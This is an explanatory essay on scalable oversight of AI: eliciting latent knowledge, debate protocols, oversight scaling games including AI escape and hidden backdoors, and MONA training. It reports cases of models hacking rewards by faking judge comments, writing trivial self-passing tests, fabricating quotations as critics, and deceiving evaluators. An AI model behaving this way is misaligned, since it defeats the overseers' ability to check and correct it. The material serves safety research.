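Developers could then have AI assistants teach the operator new science. But a network may need much less computing to acquire knowledge through training than anyone would need to turn that knowledge into explanations. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, may take far less computing than explaining why it folds that way. With any realistic amount of computing, the vault's AI could still use tricks that the operator had not learned.

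In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. In one proposal, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports the diamond missing the first nine times and safe the tenth, although the theft has hardly changed. The direct translator gives the same answer every time. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer changes abruptly when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

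This fails if the predictor stores what it knows in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply.

These counterexamples show only that training could still produce a human simulator under the proposed methods, not that it would. The center deliberately set this strict standard because it feared that methods that work on today's systems might fail on stronger ones before anyone had time to replace them.

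### What researchers know in 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The clearest recent result is negative. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable given what it has observed, whether or not it is true. They then prove two theorems about training in which the score depends on an evaluator's best guess:

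- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, then every system that performs as well as possible gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then training *may* still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers.

The second theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the system or favour one kind of internal process over another. It also doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues considered central. If the system has no concept that matches "diamond", it's unclear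 what an honest translation would be.

More sensors would not always help, because a fact can be hidden from people who have all the data. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone sends its laser measurements straight to its operator, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

Developers could try to get around the theorem by looking inside the system. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Karvonen and others trained language models to explain other models' internal activity. Developers still have to test these explanations on cases where they know the answer, so they face the same question of whether the results hold in other cases.

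Some early evidence from language models was encouraging. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, reports comparing how well a model can recognise a flawed answer with how well it can describe the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model could detect flaws it didn't describe. The gap was surprisingly small, though it did not shrink as models got larger.

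By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever about making existing models behave well. But *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says that no one has yet solved the problem of supervising systems whose actions people no longer understand. Leike's team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of difficult tasks with no clear-cut answer and made little progress. Leike also wrote that people could still read and understand what the models produced. By October that was no longer true of some mathematics, since an expert found the first version of OpenAI's proof about 3-SAT unreadable. The proof checker Lean could check that proof, but no such program can check a plan to protect a diamond.

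### Whether people can check a plan by reading it

If no one can guarantee honest answers, the overseer has to examine the plan itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this is hopeless for a sufficiently powerful system. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a system that outperforms people in some field considers options they would never think of, and that its actions take effect through a world they only partly understand. People could foresee everything its actions would do only if it were much weaker than they are in that field.

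Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a complete and accurate design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then.

That person could still find out whether the design worked by switching on the finished machine and feeling the cold air, which is easier than judging the design itself. Judging the machine's safety would take longer. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs in the 1930s as a safe coolant, and chemists realised only in the 1970s that these gases damage the ozone layer.

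Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Leike agrees and gives figures from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. When two committees judged the same papers, they reached the same decision 77% of the time.

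Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each chose a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Leike reports 94% agreement on accepting the papers with the highest ratings, so reviewers seem better at recognising outstanding work than at sorting the rest.

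Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours. Shoppers can compare phones, but they need laboratory equipment to tell whether a food supplement contains what its label promises, and poor supplements flood the market. The most important exception for an overseer is code that might be dangerous to run. If people have to review it without running it, Leike suspects that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

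### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the principle is much weaker than it looks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that he and Christiano disagree mainly about how easy it is to check solutions.

Defenders of the principle that checking is easier than producing often cite problems like 3-SAT, where a solution seems much harder to find than to check. Computer scientists define this class of problems as the ones whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples support the principle only for cases where checking is already easy.

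Wentworth's counterexample is the *halting problem*. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose a program *H* could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, running forever if *H* predicts that it will halt and halting otherwise. *H* would be wrong about *D*, so *H* cannot always be correct.

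Individual programs can be very hard to judge too. A program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that this program never stops.

An overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, though. Someone who needs a program that halts can ask for one that obviously does, such as a loop that counts down from 40, and reject anything less clear. Similarly, an overseer could reject any plan unless its proposer gives a convincing reason to believe in it. That reason can be a certificate and doesn't have to explain every step. For example, the full check on a chess endgame table justifies a 262-move win that no grandmaster understands.

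### The price of rejecting unexplained plans

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. Only 30% of the good plans come with a justification that convinces the overseer. The result then depends on how often bad plans also come with a convincing justification.

| Bad plans with a convincing justification | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
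|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 270 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 270 | 30 | 10% |

The overseer gives up 630 good plans in every row. In the last row they gain nothing in return, because 10% of the approved plans are bad, the same share as among all the plans proposed. The policy works only if bad plans are harder to justify convincingly than good ones.

Wentworth doubts that it is, at least when the system has learned to win approval. Such a system searches for arguments that persuade. If an argument fooled everyone, nobody would know, so the apparent rarity of such arguments is weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth also points to juries, which often reach wrong verdicts even though a lawyer on each side is there to expose the other's errors.

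The other side replies that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, yet outsiders can usually see the trick soon after someone points it out. If that holds for plans, an overseer could have a second AI system look for flaws and point them out. The contest's tricks come from human programmers, however, so they don't show what a stronger system could hide.

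A justification may also leave out harms that nobody thought to ask about. Wentworth mentions the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building where it grew and probably gave it no thought. A system could cause similar damage without planning to deceive anyone. The overseer could ask a broad question, such as whether people will be happy with the result, but the honest answer might be yes if they would never notice the damage.

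Rejecting plans also puts a careful overseer at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that choose plans humans can't understand could be so effective that someone will use them despite the risk. One overseer's refusal wouldn't prevent that, which is one reason they looked for a way to get honest answers from the AI instead.

### Work that people are good at judging

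The number of good plans that an overseer has to give up depends on the kind of work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on having AI do safety research, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate, which anyone can read off.
- Ordinary science rarely comes down to one number, but experiments and mathematics let people test its claims, and experts have often reached agreement.
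- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, offers no test beyond thinking and arguing. Disagreements there are widespread and persist.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about AI doing research that people can measure or test, and worries most about conceptual work. Plans also vary in how easily people can measure or test them. The racing drone's team could compare lap times, and the X-29's engineers could test their model's predictions in flight. People can do little except argue about a year-long plan to raise a company's sales until it begins. They can test parts of it, for example by trying a new price in one city, but not the parts that work only if the company does everything at once.

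An overseer can also judge the process that produced a plan instead of the plan itself. Most people who trust a physics textbook can't check its contents, so they rely on what they know about the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith points out that this evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Researchers often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but with an AI system they have to work out whether its behaviour on tasks they can check will carry over to tasks they can't. Developers of the vault's reporter face this difficulty. Experiments on the system's behaviour can help, unless the system is deliberately misleading people to gain power, in which case it may behave well in the experiments too.

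Carlsmith discusses AI systems about as good as the best human researchers. Yudkowsky had far better systems in mind, and the case for optimism is weaker for those.

### Approval before the outcome exists

Leike's examples mostly involve finished things, such as a phone on sale or a completed paper. An overseer deciding whether to approve an execution-dependent plan has only a description, a prediction or a simulation to judge. The vault's owner could have a jeweller test the diamond the next morning, but has to approve the plan the evening before, when only the predicted footage exists.

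If mistakes are easy to undo, the overseer can let the plan run and judge the result. If they aren't, the judgement made beforehand has to be much more reliable. Suppose a plan gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. It is worth approving, on average, only if its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
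| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

A reviewer who is right three times out of four is useful when a bad plan would lose as much as a good one would gain. If the possible loss is 999 times the gain, that reviewer's approval isn't enough to justify the plan unless there were already excellent reasons to trust it. Reviewing papers is easy partly because nothing terrible happens when a reviewer misses an error.

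Judging results has its own danger if the system learns from those judgements, because a system rewarded for what people see afterwards can earn more reward by controlling what they see. Christiano describes a tension between this incentive to seize the sensors and the drawback of judging plans in advance, which loses some of the benefit of what the system knows and its overseers don't.

Overseers can let a slow plan start, watch the early results, and stop it if something looks wrong. They have much less chance to do this with a fast plan. Knight Capital's staff saw the unwanted positions growing from the moment the market opened and still needed 45 minutes to stop the orders. If a plan takes its irreversible steps in the first second, people may see the first result too late to stop anything.

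## Letting AI advisers argue before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to expose the flaws in each other's answers. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and in training one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

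### One line through the tree

Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win from a chess position, and Bob denies it. If there are 30 possible moves at every turn and the game lasts another 40 turns, it can continue in about 10⁵⁹ ways. No judge could look through them all, but Alice and Bob can settle the dispute by playing the game, with Alice as White. The judge then follows 40 moves, checks that each is legal, and sees who won.

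If Alice is right, she has a winning answer to everything Bob might try; otherwise, Bob has a defence against everything she might try. The 40 positions on the board are therefore evidence about the whole tree, provided both players chose the best moves available, whereas 40 random moves would give the judge almost no evidence.

Arguments in words also branch, and a debate follows one branch in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and temperatures, because neither side argued about them. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has stopped defending Alaska.

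### What the theorem assumes

To find out how much debate could add in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program. Its running time can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length, which rules out exhaustive search. Alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system supplies a solution, the judge can also confirm that a 3-SAT problem is solvable. If two systems debate and play optimally, it can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

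Counting prime numbers shows why the judge needs to do so little work. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
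| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. For a range of about a trillion numbers, the same debate would take 40 rounds.

Bob won because he always knew which half contained the false count. The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally and so always have this knowledge, but real debaters can share a weakness. If two copies of KataGo had played out a position with one of the large rings that it misjudged, both might well have overlooked the capture, and the judge would have learned the wrong answer.

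Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with a game simple enough for the debaters to play close to optimally. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels.

Plans whose results depend on chance are harder to debate. If chance played no part in a drone's flight, Alice could describe it step by step, and Bob could narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check against the laws of motion. But when the wind is random, Alice can argue that the drone will drift off course by including a gust to the left at every step. If each gust has a one in ten chance, none of them looks suspicious, yet the chance of 40 independent gusts in a row is one in 10⁴⁰. Bob might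 expose her by pointing to the average wind, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists, and they left the general problem open.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates, many about physics problems, in which people played all the roles. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to counter them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, that did not know how the debate had continued.

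They had no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know must contain an error, although neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none, and divides her claim into two parts:

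1. It has no factor below some number *X*.
2. It has no factor above *X*.

Bob knows that at least one part is false. He can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and the number was chosen to make them extremely hard to find. If he guesses, Alice splits the part he picks in two again, and after enough rounds the debate almost certainly ends on a small range that contains no factor.

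An honest argument and a dishonest one can look much the same to the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss it 98% of the time.

These arguments are also quite easy to produce. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind have only about a one in a thousand chance of all being true. But the debater can use all of them to support the answer without knowing which are false.

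The two sides' full arguments may be too long to write out for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short even when the version a human can judge is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted mainly for arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

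### Probabilities in place of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely the various combinations of them are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. In the next round she defends that subclaim by dividing it further, and the rounds continue until the debate reaches something a human can judge. Her score depends on how far off Bob's probability was, and she loses points if she named the wrong direction.

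Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, while also saying that they cannot all be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a human could judge that subclaim immediately, Alice would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more about the subclaims than Bob's numbers reflect.

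Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest Alice from gaining more than a small amount on average. This Bob needs more computing than Alice, but the increase is manageable if each claim has only a few subclaims. An honest Alice is sure to do well under two conditions:

- She can answer every subclaim that might come up.
- Her argument is *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

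Suppose Alice argues that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion would hold even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 40 of its subclaims, ρ is 40, because the errors could be spread so that no two occur together. The method takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it would help little with a plan that fails if any one of its 40 steps is wrong.

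When an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat a false conclusion, but he may also defeat a true one. An overseer using this method therefore gives up some good plans for safety, as would one who rejected every plan without a convincing justification. However, the safety guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Alice could still win with a false conclusion on a rare question, and that question might have the worst consequences. The proof also assumes that the human's final judgement is correct.

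Arguments of this kind can be hard to check. An earlier version of this one had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the present authors found and repaired the error.

### Chess advisers of unknown loyalty

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) suggests using chess to study advice that the recipient cannot fully evaluate. A player would receive suggestions from a much stronger program that either tried to help them win or secretly tried to make them lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind of program, but not which one they had. In one version, a loyal and a disloyal adviser would argue in front of the player.

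It can make sense to follow advice blindly even if the adviser is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of *N* doors. A player who guesses at random succeeds with probability 1/*N*, so the player should follow the adviser whenever the chance that it is friendly is higher than 1/*N*. With 20 doors, a 6% chance is enough. A chess player with a reasonable position has much more to lose. Suppose the player would win half the time alone, 95% of the time by obeying a friendly program, and 5% of the time by obeying a hostile one. The player should then obey blindly only if the program is more likely to be friendly than hostile.

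A hostile program would have to mix good advice with bad, because a player who noticed an obvious blunder would stop listening. A friendly program's best move may look so strange that the player suspects sabotage, so it might do better to recommend slightly weaker moves that the player can follow up, as the skill-compatible programs did.

Volunteers on the forum LessWrong later tried something similar, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weaker player faced a computer with advice from one honest and two dishonest advisers. The player's strength was equivalent to a rating of roughly 800–900, and the advisers' to about 1500–1600. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points.

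The player won, and reported that judging whether a suggested move was good was much easier than thinking of one. Judging the advisers was harder, and the player put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray the player later, but the computer opponent played too badly for the game to last that long. The liar had also warned that an attractive queen move, which the honest adviser had recommended, could get the queen trapped. The liar meant this as a baseless scare, but analysis after the game showed that the danger was real.

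In the second game, a beginner played Black with three advisers rated about 1900, again one honest and two dishonest. They talked over text chat and had three hours for the whole game. The beginner had trouble with chess notation and once played a different pawn move from the one the advisers had suggested. The advisers could hardly discuss any line beyond a move or two, so they argued about general strategy. This helped the dishonest advisers, because a principle such as "attack quickly" can support a bad move as easily as a good one, and the honest adviser could not show the beginner the moves that refuted a bad suggestion.

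On move 22, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was running short and the beginner took the rook at once. White captured Black's queen on the next move and gave checkmate twelve moves after the blunder. Afterwards the beginner was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, but had not realised there were two liars.

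The organiser never held a third game, and two games show very little. At the usual 95% confidence level, one win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the size of the skill gap and the player's experience, and no one played comparison games without advisers or with only honest ones. Participants and readers disagreed about whether the trouble with notation had spoiled the second game. Some thought it had, because a person supervising AI would at least know the basics. Others replied that overseers do get basic things wrong, and that a good adviser has to prevent such mistakes.

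One reader suggested starting with a simpler experiment in which nobody lies. A person would play with the help of one chess engine to establish a baseline, then with two engines of different strengths without knowing which was which. If they did about as well as with the better engine alone, they must have been able to tell which engine gave the better advice.

Whether a person can tell which engine is better may depend on how chess games are decided. A player rated 300 points above another scores about 85% against them. If a game were the sum of 30 small, independent contests, one for each move, the advantage on any single move would be about 5.5 (√30) times smaller, and the better engine would come out ahead on only about 58% of moves. But if a few moves decide the game, a person could often tell the engines apart on those moves. The capture on move 22 was one of them, and even a beginner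 could have seen in a few minutes that it lost the queen.

### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used ratings to study a wide range of gaps between AI systems. They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to catch or stop a *Houdini* that is trying to evade oversight. Each model received a separate rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

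1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used that score as a rough measure of general ability and fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with it.

They used the lines to estimate how likely *nested* oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every link in this chain, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for the steps of a long plan. The table shows the estimated probability of success when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of links for each game.

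| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated five-month scenario | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is only 1.7 percentage points above guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a Guard acting at random almost never wins, so Debate's apparent lead over them is no reason to prefer it.

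The slopes of the lines are more informative. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from general ability than the defenders did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding one that did.

The estimates assume that the lines continue beyond the models tested, that each link succeeds or fails independently, and that a model which has passed oversight can be trusted to oversee the next. The last assumption may be the weakest. The models in these games also deceived on instruction, which may be easier to catch than deception a system has learned by itself.

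### Debate with people and with models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

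In the main experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference favours debate, but the debate group started lower. Its accuracy was below chance, so it would have risen to 50% if the debate had merely confused people into answering at random. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer, which is not clearly better than chance. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

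Language models gained less from judging debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Panels of several models did not significantly improve accuracy. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority were more likely to give in than judges in a mistaken minority, which is the opposite of what should happen in a debate. When the panel consisted of different models, judges in a mistaken minority were more likely to give in.

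Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked into why the results vary. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic did not have to argue for a side it considered wrong. Adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

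Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise objections as if they were just more opinions. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond that of a single critique. The theory of debate depends on following a dispute through many levels, so their judges may have benefited more from a second opinion than from debate itself.

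Results can differ when debate is used to train a model, because the debaters can then learn what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a weaker model that judged its answers without knowing the correct ones. When trained without a critic, the model learned to win approval by adding comments written as if they came from the judge. By the later stages of training, it did this in nearly every answer, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

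Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to play a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge remained about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy held up, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

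The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit keeps the debate balanced but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. With a still weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the other side of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. In those debates at least, lying was no harder than refuting a lie until the other side could reply, which helped restore the judge's accuracy.

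A program could check the answers to every task in both studies, which is how the researchers knew who was right. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for judgements such as whether a business plan will mislead customers. In those cases, a judge will probably find it harder to tell persuasion from good reasoning.

### When each careful judgement is expensive

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, describes an AI system that takes far too many actions for people to examine each one. People could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but overseers can make only a few judgements, each slow and expensive. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central to scalable oversight than the one often discussed, in which no human could ever understand the system's actions.

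Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a week to review 100,000 actions. It could spend 36 seconds on each, too little to notice anything subtle. If a proper review takes five hours, the team could review 200 actions, or 0.2%. If a critic's objections cut that time to 15 minutes, it could review 4,000, or 4%. If the team chose those at random, a harmful action would still have a 96% chance of escaping review, so the team would also need a quick way to pick out suspicious actions.

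Fewer judgements may be enough for training, because what the system learns from one judgement can affect many later actions. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn more from each example, it may be better to collect far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. Irving and colleagues suggested also saving human time by training a model to predict how people would judge a debate and letting it handle most cases. But that model would then be the weaker judge, and debaters would learn to exploit it.

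In theory, a judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate about a long calculation. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most 23 *bits*, or yes-or-no values. Twenty identify the step Bob disputes, and three give Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

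This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. It also measures how much the judge reads, not how hard the disputed point is to settle. Checking one step of arithmetic takes a moment, but a dispute about a plan might depend on whether a supplier will keep its word, which an expert could spend a week investigating.

Shlegeris also distinguishes between reviewing too few actions and reviewing them too late. Hiring more reviewers helps with the first problem but does little for the second if each review still takes 15 minutes. An AI agent can sometimes wait that long before a risky step, though this makes it less efficient, but the racing drone cannot wait. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, during which each action would have its own debate. Once trained, the system could act without debate. People could judge debates about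 a small sample of a drone's simulated manoeuvres, taking as long as they needed. Once the drone was flying, they would be relying on its behaviour in that sample to carry over to situations they had never judged.

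## Rewarding only steps whose value an overseer can foresee

Debate is meant to help a judge notice bad steps. Developers can also try to train an AI system so that it has no reason to learn the bad steps a judge would miss. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, developed at Google DeepMind and called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of its future value. The drawback is that the system also fails to learn good steps whose value nobody foresaw.

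The overseer rates steps during training and can take as long as necessary, so developers could use the method for systems that later act too fast for anyone to follow.

An AI system *hacks* its reward when it scores well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in one step by flattering users to get good ratings. MONA is aimed at hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, such as covering a camera and then taking a diamond. These can be much harder to detect, because an early step can disable the checks on later ones or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

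### What earns a step its credit

Suppose an agent takes *n* steps and receives the reward *r*ᵢ after step *i*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that step with its own reward and everything that follows:

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(*n*−*i*)*r*ₙ

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A step that earns nothing by itself is still reinforced if high rewards tend to follow it, whatever the reason. MONA credits the step with only

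*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose an agent handles complaints for a company, and its score comes from a customer survey. It first decides when to send the survey, then how to deal with the complaints. It can solve people's problems or promise refunds that never arrive. Customers will still believe the promise if they get the survey at once, but not if they get it a week later.

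The overseer has never thought of false promises. They think a survey after a week is slightly more useful because customers will know by then whether the problem has gone away. They forecast a value of 0.6 for the later survey and 0.5 for the immediate one. With γ = 1, the first step gets the following credit.

| Survey | Complaints | Forecast for first step | Survey score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
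|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a week | Solved | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| After a week | False promises | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| At once | Solved | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| At once | False promises | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training settles on the immediate survey and false promises, even though it also counts the overseer's forecast. Under MONA, later events don't affect the credit for the survey, so the agent learns to wait a week. After the wait, solving problems earns 0.7 and false promises earn 0.2, so the agent learns to solve problems rather than commit a fraud the overseer never suspected.

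This worked only because the overseer happened to prefer the later survey. If they had preferred the immediate one, perhaps because more customers answer it, the agent would have chosen it too. It would then have learned to make false promises, which would earn 0.9 in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble on the first half of a hack this way, and offer no guarantee against it. They think it is much less likely than a hack that training searches for.

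The MONA paper does prove that an ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the immediate result of its current step and the reward and approval for that step. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to make the step look better than it is.

### Easy tests, hidden nationality and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings designed to make multi-step hacks appear. In the two that used language models, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and ratings and differed only in how training assigned credit.

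In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini to be a bad programmer because it would otherwise have had little to learn.

After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was exploiting its own tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used the standard sorting function. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written themselves, while MONA agents did better on thorough tests that neither had seen.

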